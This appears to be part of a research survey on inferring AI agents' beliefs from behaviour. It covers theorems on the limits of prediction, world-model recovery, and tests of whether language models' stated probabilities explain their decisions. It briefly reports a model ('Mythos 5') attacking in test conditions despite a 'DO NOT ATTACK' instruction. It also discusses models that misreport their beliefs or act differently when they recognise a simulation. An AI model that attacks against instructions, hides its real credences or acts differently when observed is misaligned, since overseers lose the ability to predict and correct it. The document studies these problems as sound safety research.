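Some changes to the set-up help because they make the agent's beliefs matter less. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that is told it has no access and then finds a working connection must either reject the claim or explain the connection away, as Mythos 5 did. An instruction not to access the internet applies whether the agent thinks the internet is real or fake. Instructions also worked better than information in the AISI replays. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information that had made no difference, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

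## A medical AI whose behaviour in training does not reveal its beliefs

Anthropic and AISI had full records of what Mythos 5 did when it behaved badly in odd conditions, and still could not establish what it had believed. The same problem can arise with an agent that does its job well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even a perfect and endless record of an agent's behaviour can leave open what it believes and what it will do when conditions change. The paper's main example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how well its two treatments work. Someone who has only watched it cannot tell which treatment it will choose once its patients start taking a second drug.

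### Structural causal models and grounding

To state an agent's beliefs about cause and effect precisely enough for the proof, Bellot and colleagues use a structural causal model, a standard tool in the study of causation. It lists variables and gives a rule for working out each one's value from the values of its causes. Some of the causes are hidden, and the model gives only their probabilities. The medical example has three visible variables. *D* is the treatment (0 or 1), *Z* is the patient's blood pressure, simplified to two levels (0 and 1), and *Y* is the outcome (1 if the patient recovers, 0 if not). A hidden factor, *U*, stands for everything else about the patient, such as fitness or attitude to health.

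An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. Normally *U* determines a patient's blood pressure, *Z*. A drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at 1 replaces that rule with *Z* = 1, and this intervention is written do(*Z* = 1). Giving the drug is different from selecting patients whose blood pressure is already 1, because those patients may also be fitter than the rest, and the drug does not make anyone fitter.

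Here the agent's world model, its account of what causes what, is a structural causal model that may differ from the true one. It represents the beliefs the agent acts on, not necessarily how the agent works inside. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its world model. The agent is "grounded" in an environment if, for every action it could take there, it assigns the true probabilities to everything that may follow.

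Grounding makes the observer's job much easier, because an observer who has measured how often patients recover in training also knows what the AI believes about recovery there. Without grounding, a record of the AI's choices would show only which treatment it preferred. The observer still has to predict what the AI will do outside training.

### Two world models that fit the same record

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. The AI might have either of two world models, Model A or Model B, which agree about everything that happens in training. The table shows which treatment works for each type, first in training and then with the second drug holding blood pressure at 1.

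| Patient type | *Z* in training | What works in training (both models) | What works at *Z* = 1 in Model A | What works at *Z* = 1 in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| Success rate of treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
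| Success rate of treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Treatment 1 does better in training, so the AI prefers it there. When the second drug arrives, an AI with Model A has even more reason to give treatment 1, while an AI with Model B switches to treatment 0.

The difference comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5. Nobody has seen these patients with a blood pressure of 1, so a world model can contain any assumption about how they would respond and still match the record. Types 1 and 4 always had that blood pressure, so the models must agree about them. More training data would not distinguish the models, because both give the same probability to everything the observer can see.

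This AI's beliefs may be determinate and stable, and we assume it acts on them. It fails only the last of the four conditions in the argument about prediction, because an observer cannot discover its beliefs from its behaviour.

### Why neither treatment can be ruled out

The observer can still set limits. With blood pressure held at 1, the 40% of patients in types 1 and 4 respond just as they did in training. Treatment 0 cures half of them, or 0.2 of all patients, and treatment 1 cures all of them, or 0.4 of all patients. The other 60% might all recover or all fail to. The success rate that the AI expects must therefore lie in these ranges:

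treatment 0: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

treatment 1: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

The preference gap in favour of a treatment is the utility the AI expects from it minus the utility it expects from the other treatment. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lowest in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the gap in favour of treatment 1 is above zero in every world model that fits the record. But that gap can be as low as −0.4, its value in Model B. The observer is even further from ruling out treatment 1. In the worst case, treatment 1 would cure everyone on the second drug and treatment 0 would cure only type 4, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 would be −0.8. The observer did learn something from the record, since both lower limits would have been −1 without it.

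An agent is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent, and the medical AI meets neither. Weak predictability would often be enough for safety, because the observer may only need to know that the agent will not take one dangerous option.

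Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to any number of options, and to agents that know some facts *c* about the case in front of them. Suppose an intervention sets *Z* to *z*. Write *L*(*d*) for the lowest expected utility that option *d* can have in any world model that fits the record, and *H*(*e*) for the highest that option *e* can have. The observer can rule out some option *e* if and only if there is another option *d* for which *L*(*d*) − *H*(*e*) > 0, where:

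*L*(*d*) = E_d[*Y* | *c*, *z*] × P_d(*c*, *z*) / (P_d(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P_d(*z*))

*H*(*e*) = (E_e[*Y* | *c*, *z*] × P_e(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P_e(*z*)) / (P_e(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P_e(*z*))

P_d and E_d are the probabilities and average utilities in training when the agent takes option *d*, with utility scaled to run from 0 to 1. The observer can rule out an option exactly when some alternative's worst case is better than that option's best case. The "only if" half makes this a limit on prediction. Whenever the test fails, some world model fits the whole record and has *e* no worse than *d*, so no analysis of the same record could show that *d* is better.

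The test is simpler when the agent knows nothing about the individual case and its choice does not affect *Z*. Among the training cases that already had *Z* = *z*, option *d* must lead *e* by more than the share of cases that did not:

P_d(*z*, *Y* = 1) − P_e(*z*, *Y* = 1) > 1 − P(*z*)

For the medical AI, the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is less than the share of 0.6. The lead cannot exceed P(*z*), so if the new condition had held in less than half of training, no results could have ruled anything out. The AI's behaviour is far easier to predict under familiar conditions. Suppose that 90% of patients had had a blood pressure of 1, and that within this group treatment 1 had cured 0.8 of all patients and treatment 0 had cured 0.3. The lead of 0.5 would exceed the share of 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the AI would give treatment 1.

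### More training environments, and changes of an unknown kind

An agent that trains in several environments is easier to predict. Theorem 2 covers the case where, in some of those environments, experimenters have already fixed part of what the new intervention will fix. Each environment sets limits on what the agent can expect from each option, and the observer uses the tightest ones.

Suppose that a new clinic will fix both the blood pressure and the diet of its patients. In ordinary training, 60% of patients have the right blood pressure and 60% have the right diet, independently of each other. Only 36% have both, so the training record doesn't cover the other 64%. If the AI has also trained on a ward that fixes diet, the record from that ward leaves out only 40%. If the AI had trained with patients on the second drug from the start, grounding would cover that drug and nobody would have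 to guess about it.

A change like do(*Z* = 1) is unusually well specified. Often an agent knows only that something is different, for instance that blood pressure has other causes in patients at another hospital. By Theorem 3, if the agent knows which variables have new rules but not what the rules are, the observer cannot rule out any option, whatever the training record contains. This is because the AI might believe that the change reversed every patient's blood pressure. Every patient would then have a blood pressure at which nobody has observed them. Treatment 0 could cure all of them and treatment 1 none in one world model, and the reverse in another, so the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

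Knowing some facts about the new setting helps a little. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the AI to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, and telling it this figure. For a patient at that level, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least 1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.9, or about −0.56. The limit for treatment 0 stays at −1. These limits are cautious, so the AI could be more predictable than they imply.

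### Whether the agent regards its decision as fair

Behaviour is an even poorer guide to some of an agent's moral beliefs. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have served them equally well had they belonged to another group, such as the other sex. An agent believes its decision is fair in this sense if its world model gives the same expected utility in both cases.

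Suppose a treatment works for 70% of women. The record contains one outcome for each woman and nothing about how she would have fared as a man. A world model can fit this record whether it has all of these women recover as men or none of them. The AI could therefore believe that being male would have changed their recovery rate by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. By Theorem 5, this range always has a width of 1 and always includes 0. So an observer can never conclude from behaviour that an agent regards its decision as unfair, or that it regards the decision as even nearly fair.

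The result depends on the definition, because behaviour does limit what an agent can believe about direct discrimination, which compares average outcomes when only group membership changes. Behaviour also limits beliefs about harm. Treatment 1 harms a patient, compared with treatment 0, if treatment 0 would have cured them and treatment 1 does not. In training, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 fails to cure 40%, so the AI must believe that treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40% of patients. In Models A and B, it harms 20%, all of type 3.

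### Agents that are only roughly right

No real agent has exactly correct beliefs, even about its training. To see how much this matters, Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1. They drew sets of probabilities at random within that limit. The lowest preference gaps they found were −0.55 in favour of treatment 1 and −0.88 in favour of treatment 0, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 under exact beliefs. Random draws can miss the worst case, and moving 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9.

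The AI might also have a slightly different goal from the one its makers intended. Suppose it pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a recovery. The lower limits on the gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two are related, the limits fall to −1 and the record is useless for this purpose.

Knowledge about causes narrows the limits again. The example works because a hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Without this factor, the patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 would be typical of everyone. An AI that knew this would expect treatment 0 to cure half of the patients on the second drug and treatment 1 to cure all of them, so the observer could confidently predict that it would choose treatment 1. Weaker assumptions about causes narrow the limits less.

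### How far the result reaches

The theorems apply to an agent that chooses the best or nearly best option according to its world model. They do not cover an agent that acts from habit, like the folder agent with its routine for names beginning with "tmp". Such an agent might be easier or harder to predict. The theorems also assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops, although blood pressure and medication affect each other over time.

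The theorems also assume that the observer sees what the agent does and what happens next, but cannot question the agent or look inside it. Later sections examine what questioning and looking inside could add. Bellot and colleagues mention that one could ask a language model what it would do after an intervention, but they doubt that its answer would always match its actions.

A doctor might find Model B far-fetched, because in it treatment 0 starts to work on every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes, and treatment 1 stops working on every such patient it used to cure. The theorems count every world model that fits the record, however strange, and the paper lists this as a possible limitation. An observer who can tell which world models are plausible may still predict the AI's behaviour well where the theorems rule out certainty. This probably works for an AI that learned medicine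 from the same textbooks as the doctor. It works less well for systems that generalise in ways people don't expect, and those are the systems people most need to predict.

Two other works suggest the same. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) considers an observer who has an agent's world model, knows its planning method, and wants to know which of the two is causing poor results. However many episodes are recorded, the observer may be unable to tell, because the answer may depend on actions the agent never tried. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment in which language-model agents kept to assigned belief systems and motivations over thousands of decisions, and other networks were used to identify these from the agents' actions. With one common type of network, success at identifying belief systems levelled off at 24%, and bigger networks did no better. Another method might still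 extract more information from the same actions.

### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment, and that an observer can work out the model from the agent's behaviour. Adapting well means having low regret, which is how far the expected utility of the agent's policy falls short of the best policy's. If the agent has zero regret, the observer can recover the true model exactly in almost all of the decision problems Richens and Everitt consider. If the regret is small, the error in the recovered model is at most roughly proportional to it.

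Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the proof as a search for the points at which the agent changes its mind. The medical AI can show how this works. Suppose that a share α of patients take the second drug, and that the AI knows α but not which patients they are. Treatment 1 leads by 0.2 among patients without the drug. Among patients with it, treatment 1 leads by 0.6 in Model A and trails by 0.4 in Model B. The overall preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is then:

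Model A: 0.2 × (1 − α) + 0.6 × α = 0.2 + 0.4α

Model B: 0.2 × (1 − α) − 0.4 × α = 0.2 − 0.6α

An AI with Model A never switches, while an AI with Model B switches to treatment 0 once more than a third of patients take the drug. An observer who sees the switch at one third can work out from the equation that the AI expects treatment 1 to trail treatment 0 by 0.4 when everyone takes the drug. The proof repeats this step with many interventions to recover the whole model.

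The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the observer's evidence. Richens and Everitt assume the observer can see how the agent responds to a great many interventions, and the observer of the medical AI lacks that evidence. In practice someone would have to stage those interventions, probably in simulation, and an agent that recognises a simulation may not behave as it would with real patients.

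The proof also assumes the agent's goal is known. Levine points out that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour, as with the folder agent's restraint. He adds that the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state. Suppose that the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its behaviour then fixes an estimate of *P* whose error is at most:

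√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, we can estimate *P* to within 0.1 from a perfect agent, and to within about 0.14 from an agent that succeeds only half as often. The error shrinks as the goals get longer, so the estimates are most accurate for agents that plan furthest ahead.

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals and see which it chooses. In the version in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent might choose between trying for exactly six successes in nine attempts at some action and trying for exactly seven. A perfect agent picks the number it is more likely to achieve. If it prefers seven to both six and eight, the chance of success on each attempt must be between 0.7 and 0.8.

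Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The procedure recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that agents concerned only with the next step need no world model. An agent can always make the best choice for immediate goals whatever the environment's probabilities are, in which case its behaviour reveals nothing about them.

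An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. If two things always change together, it can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this when an intervention changes only one of them. Testing the medical AI on a hundred new goals might therefore fail to show what it expects a drug that fixes blood pressure to do.

These methods recover facts about the environment, assuming the agent is good at its tasks. To predict a mistaken agent, an observer needs to know its beliefs, including the false ones. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure also recovers those beliefs if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model. But this assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it consistently, which is much of what the observer wanted to find out.

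Real agents are also competent at only some parts of a task. An agent that shops online may handle search pages well and checkout forms badly. Lu and colleagues prove that a model recovered from an agent's behaviour can be accurate for the steps the agent has mastered. For the other steps, any model that fits the behaviour will be partly wrong about the real environment. The method is therefore least informative about the parts of the world where the agent is weakest, which is where people most need a warning.

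### World models that people can inspect

Another approach is to build AI systems whose world models people can read. Bellot and colleagues hope the limits they found will strengthen the case for this. Someone who could read the medical AI's world model would only have to look up how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 respond when their blood pressure is 1.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a system of this sort called Scientist AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a world model that forms theories to explain observations, joined to an engine that answers questions and states how uncertain it is. It would not pursue goals in the world, but it could serve as a guardrail by judging the likely effects of actions that another AI recommends. People would then depend less on knowing the other AI's beliefs, because the guardrail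 could block a dangerous treatment even if nobody knew why the medical AI had chosen it. But the guardrail's own beliefs would need to be true and to cover the case at hand. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define how much of the world the model would include, so it may or may not cover people's social and mental lives.

Some researchers have language models write a world model as program code, which people can read line by line. But *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that in realistic applications there is no true model to compare the code with. Automatic checks can confirm that the code's probabilities add up to 1, but a world model can pass them and still be wrong about what a drug does, or leave out the people whom an action would affect.

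Capable agents may also come to operate in areas that people cannot yet model accurately. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from the agents themselves in such cases, though nobody has yet scaled their procedure to complex environments. Wherever it comes from, a readable world model helps people predict what an agent will do only if the agent uses that model to make decisions.

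## Medical diagnosis: whether stated probabilities explain decisions

An observer who can't infer a medical AI's beliefs from its behaviour can ask about them. Language models readily state probabilities, but these may have little to do with whatever produces their decisions, in which case they don't help predict those decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease (an elicited belief) and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis of the same patient. They then check whether any nearly rational agent could hold that probability and make that decision.

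Economists who study people's beliefs face a similar problem. They often pay for accurate answers, assuming that people want money, and they have found that stating a probability can change what a person does next. A language model's goals are unknown, so Yamin and colleagues make no assumptions about them. Stating a probability also can't affect a decision the model makes in a fresh conversation, because that conversation contains no record of the earlier answer.

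### An agent that is nearly rational

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. That is too much to ask of a real system, so Yamin and colleagues test for a "perturbed utility maximizer", which leans towards the better action without always taking it. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the patient is ill, and let *u*(*a*, ill) and *u*(*a*, well) be the utility of action *a* in each case. The expected utility of *a* is:

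v_a(*p*) = *p* × *u*(*a*, ill) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*a*, well)

Write q_a for the probability that the agent takes action *a*. The agent behaves as if it set these probabilities to make the following as large as possible, where the sum runs over all the actions:

Σ q_a × v_a(*p*) − *C*(*q*)

Without *C*, the agent would take the best action every time. *C* is a penalty that depends only on the probabilities *q*. It is strictly convex, which means that the average of two different sets of probabilities has a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties. This pulls the agent towards some fixed mixture of actions, so it sometimes takes a worse one, mostly when the options are close in value. Under one common choice of *C*, the probability of each action is proportional to *e* to the power v_a. An agent with two options then takes the better one 73% of the time if its value is higher by 1,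 and 95% if its value is higher by 3.

The observer knows neither *u* nor *C*. The definition is testable because the details of a patient can affect the agent's choice only by affecting *p*.

### Two groups of patients with the same probability

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. In the separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 18 of the 30 ill patients (60%) and 14 of the 70 healthy ones (20%). An agent with a credence of 0.3 for every patient could not tell the two groups apart, so it would diagnose the disease equally often in both, apart from chance differences. Some information about the patients therefore affects the model's diagnoses but not its stated probabilities.

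Yamin and colleagues call a stated probability sufficient if, among patients with the same stated probability, the decision is statistically independent of who is really ill. If it isn't, no perturbed utility maximizer, whatever its goals, could hold the stated probability as its credence and make these decisions.

An agent can pass the test even if its probability is inaccurate. If 50 of the 100 patients had been ill, an agent that sincerely but wrongly put each patient's chance of illness at 0.3 would still have treated the ill and the healthy alike. An unusual attitude to risk doesn't explain a failure either. Many people give small risks more weight than expected utility theory allows, but they would still treat every patient at 0.3 the same way.

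### Decisions that move in one direction

An agent could pass the sufficiency test and still make decisions that no set of goals can explain. Suppose its decisions depend only on its stated probability, and it diagnoses the disease in 20% of patients when that probability is 0.2, in 60% when it is 0.4 and in 30% when it is 0.6. If a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the diagnosis more attractive, a further rise to 0.6 must make it more attractive still. This requirement is called monotonicity.

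With only two actions, monotonicity means that the share of patients who get the diagnosis may rise with the probability or fall with it, but may not do both. The models in the study had a third option, which was to defer the decision, so the condition has to be more general. Let d_a = *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, well), which is how much better action *a* turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Then define:

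m(*p*) = Σ q_a(*p*) × d_a

For a perturbed utility maximizer, m(*p*) never falls as *p* rises. The proof is short. Take two credences, *p* and a higher one, *p*′. At *p*, the agent does at least as well with the action probabilities it uses there as with those it uses at *p*′, and at *p*′ the reverse is true. Adding the two inequalities makes the costs cancel and leaves:

(*p*′ − *p*) × (m(*p*′) − m(*p*)) ≥ 0

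Since *p*′ is greater than *p*, m(*p*′) cannot be less than m(*p*).

The observer does not know the values d_a, so Yamin and colleagues search for the values most favourable to the model. They sort its stated probabilities into five groups from lowest to highest and scale the d_a to run from 0 to 1. The score is the smallest change in m from one group to the next, ignoring neighbouring groups with the same mix of choices. A positive score means the decisions moved consistently in one direction, and a negative score means no goals can explain them.

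This test is lenient. A model would pass even if it diagnosed the disease less often when it assigned the disease a higher probability, because an agent that wanted to get diagnoses wrong would behave this way.

### What the two tests leave open

Yamin and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 5, that no further test is available to an observer who knows nothing about a model's goals and cannot look inside it. If a model passes both tests, we can invent an agent whose credence for each patient equals the model's stated probability, and which takes each action as often as the model did at that probability. Because the model's choices are monotonic, some utilities and some cost *C* make them the agent's best choices. (Here *C* need only be convex, so a blend may cost exactly as much as the average.) Because the stated probability is sufficient, the agent's decisions relate to the patients'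 real condition in the same way as the model's. The full record of probabilities, decisions and illnesses is therefore the same for both, so no analysis of that record can distinguish the model from the agent.

Passing the tests does not prove that the model holds the belief it states. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to a failure to refute the report, and say the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. For example, a model that always states half its real credence would satisfy sufficiency, because each stated number corresponds to one real credence, and monotonicity, because a higher stated number always means a higher real one.

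If a model lied about its probabilities, an observer could misread its goals. Suppose the model states half its real credence and diagnoses the disease whenever its real credence exceeds 0.5, which is right for an agent that thinks a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad. The observer sees it make the diagnosis whenever the stated probability exceeds 0.25, which would be right for an agent that thinks a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a model's goals from its diagnoses in this way, using the stated probability as a proxy for its belief. Its results changed little under other ways of asking for the probability, but that check wouldn't expose a model that halved every probability.

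An observer could still use the halved numbers to predict this model's diagnoses, since it would reliably diagnose the disease when it stated 0.3. But the observer could predict wrongly on a new task. Suppose the model stated 0.4 when its real credence was 0.8, and had to advise on an operation that was worthwhile only above a probability of 0.6. The observer would expect it to advise against the operation, but it would advise in favour.

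### Sixteen combinations of model and task

Yamin and colleagues studied four diagnostic tasks. For structural heart disease they used electrocardiogram records from Columbia University Medical Center, and for diabetes a telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other two tasks, fever in children and colic in crying infants, came from probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. The team tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. These models all date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

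For each task, the researchers drew 200 cases and gave each one to the model five times. They typically described a patient's age group and test results in one sentence and asked for the probability of disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked whether it could make a decision, then what it would decide if it had to.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision still gave some information about who was ill. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows the average reduction in squared error from adding the decision, along with two other results.

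| Model | Error removed by adding the decision | Average monotonicity score | Typical change in stated probability under a reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Each average covers only four tasks, and the uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning include zero. The task mattered as much as the model. For heart disease, adding the decision removed 16% of the error on average. For diabetes, it removed 21% to 39% of the error for Llama but less than 1% for each other model.

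Yamin and colleagues describe the failures of the strongest models as small. In the example of 100 patients above, knowing the model's decisions would remove 15% of the squared error, the same as Llama's average. The reduction would be 5% if the model instead diagnosed the disease in 14 of the 30 ill patients (47%) and 17 of the 70 healthy ones (24%). That gap is much smaller than the original one between 60% and 20%, but ill patients would still get the diagnosis about twice as often as healthy ones with the same stated probability. An observer who relied on the stated probability would often be wrong about individual patients, even when it was right for the group as a whole.

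Monotonicity held up much better than sufficiency. Decisions moved strictly in one direction in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with decisions that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't move at all. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition, and the violation was very small, with a score of −0.011. The models' stated probabilities are therefore related to their decisions. But a model can meet the monotonicity condition and still fail sufficiency. Llama on the crying task had the highest monotonicity score of all the combinations and, by the study's most sensitive measure, the worst failure of sufficiency. Higher stated probabilities from Llama reliably went with more diagnoses, but they left out much of what Llama was using to decide.

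The last column of the table shows how stable the stated belief is. Yamin and colleagues reworded the question to say that they would score the answer by its squared distance from the truth, a rule under which an agent does best by stating its real credence. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed by more than twice as much. Telling a model how its answer will be scored gives it no information about the patient, so the probability should not have changed.

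### Missing information or a noisy report

A failure of sufficiency has at least two possible causes. The model may use information in its decisions that its stated probability leaves out, or it may report a definite credence imprecisely. When the researchers repeated the same question in the same words, the answers typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose a model's credence is 0.2 for some patients and 0.4 for others, and it sometimes reports both as 0.3. The patients at 0.4 are more often ill, and the model diagnoses the disease in them more often. Among all patients with a report of 0.3, the model's decisions would then be correlated with illness, even though the model used only its credence.

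The second cause is much less worrying, because an observer can reduce noise by asking more often. There is some evidence that it accounts for part of the failure: *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a belief from many of a model's answers at once, and with that belief in place of a single report, violations of sufficiency fall below 5% on average for highly capable models. (That study measures violations differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The next section describes it.)

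Wilder, a co-author of both the theory and the experiment, thinks the results make it useful to describe language models as having beliefs, at least for tasks like these. But each case involves one unknown fact and a short list of actions, and he says the approach still needs harder tests. An agent halfway through a long task faces many unknowns, and the cyberattacks described earlier suggest that its answers may then be a less reliable guide to its actions.

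### Calibration is a separate matter

Most research on language models' stated probabilities looks at calibration, or how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives many patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, about 30% of them should be ill. Yamin and colleagues checked whether poor calibration could explain their results. They adjusted each model's probabilities to match the real frequencies while keeping them in the same order, then ran the sufficiency test again. The adjusted probabilities still failed in all 16 combinations, and the measured violation grew in 15 of them. Such adjustments often merge neighbouring probabilities into one, which may have discarded some of the information in the original numbers.

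A model can be well calibrated even if its stated probabilities don't explain its decisions. In a population where 30% of people have a disease, a model could give every patient a probability of 0.3 and be perfectly calibrated. If it then diagnosed exactly the right people, an observer could not have used those probabilities to predict which patients it would diagnose. The model that halves its credences would be badly calibrated if its real credences were good ones, but an observer could learn to predict its diagnoses from the stated probabilities.

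Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the same example of a constant answer to argue that calibration is too weak a standard. They add that calibration depends on which cases are included. A model whose probabilities are right on average over all patients may be far too confident about infants and not confident enough about the elderly, and a single calibration score for all patients will not show these errors.

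### Whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

Yamin and colleagues also tested the models' coherence, using the law of iterated expectation, which says that a probability must equal the average of the probabilities one would give after learning some further fact, each weighted by how likely that fact is. Suppose that a model has not been told a patient's blood pressure. It says that there is a 40% chance that the pressure is high, that the probability of disease is 0.5 if it is high, and that the probability is 0.2 if it is not. Its overall probability of disease should then be:

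0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

If the model answers 0.25 when asked directly for the overall probability, it is incoherent by 0.07, or 28% of its direct answer. As a baseline, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model on the true probabilities. It was not perfectly coherent, but the language models were typically much less so. No language model was consistently the best, and those that did well on the tests of decisions did not always do well on coherence.

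As with the folder agent, such incoherence spoils a prediction only where a decision depends on it. The answers about blood pressure start to matter once somebody measures it, because the observer then has to know whether the model will move to 0.5 or somewhere else. (A later section looks at how models revise their beliefs when evidence actually arrives.)

Newer models do better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested the same law on seven models. The questions required the model to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful or careless, based on its past reports. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their other probabilities by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so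 averaging repeated answers would not remove them. More reasoning did not help, and the two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning.

One of the errors came from a question about batteries. Potash gave the models a table and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of where it was made. DeepSeek answered correctly for each production line, and those answers implied an overall probability of 0.605. But when asked for the overall probability directly, it answered 0.6735, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Those batteries came disproportionately from one production line, so DeepSeek had confused the effect of charging a battery slowly with the rate in a selected group. This is like predicting what a drug would do from patients with naturally high blood pressure.

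Incoherence can also be a sign of error. If two ways of working out the same probability give different answers, at least one is wrong, and an observer can see this without knowing the truth. Potash found that a model's direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth when they disagreed strongly with its other probabilities as when they agreed. Which of the two answers to trust varied between models.

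### CoherenceBench

Matta and colleagues call their set of tests CoherenceBench. Its best-known result concerns two-step questions, such as "In which country was the author of this novel born?" If the question names the author, only the second step remains, so a coherent model should be at least as confident about this shorter question as about the full one. One model they tested violated this rule on 31% of questions.

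The 31% figure comes from one model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and one way of measuring confidence. Matta and colleagues put each question to the model 16 times and took the share of answers that agreed with one another as its confidence. This assumes that how often a model gives an answer matches how strongly it believes it. If that is false, the violations may not be violations of belief. Chance also contributes to the rate, since a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 0.1. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are not just noise, because in other models the effect of rewording a question grew as they took more samples, but the 31% is based on a different measure. On a smaller set of questions, the rate for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%.

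When the Qwen model stated its confidence as a number instead, it broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions. The rate was low because the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, and two such numbers can hardly be in the wrong order, so the result isn't evidence of better beliefs. For the same reason, the model failed a simpler test. Each question has only one correct answer, so the confidences in all the different answers should add up to 1. The stated confidences missed this total by about 5 on average, which can only happen if the model stated near-certainty in several incompatible answers in turn.

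A system can also score high for coherence without being accurate. *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark for small models that answer questions with probabilities, includes, for comparison, a program that ignores the question and treats all possible answers as equally likely. It scored 89.4 for coherence, above every model, but was no more accurate than chance. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds that models differ more in coherence than in accuracy in their stock market forecasts, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

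Engineers can train a model to be more coherent. A person whose probabilities are incoherent can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts all of them. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalised a model during training whenever its probabilities allowed a Dutch book. Its coherence improved more than under training that rewarded accurate probabilities, including on kinds of question not in the training. But a model might learn to state numbers that fit together without using them in its decisions, so anyone who wants to predict those decisions would still have to run the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity.

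## Predicting sixteen answers from one inferred belief

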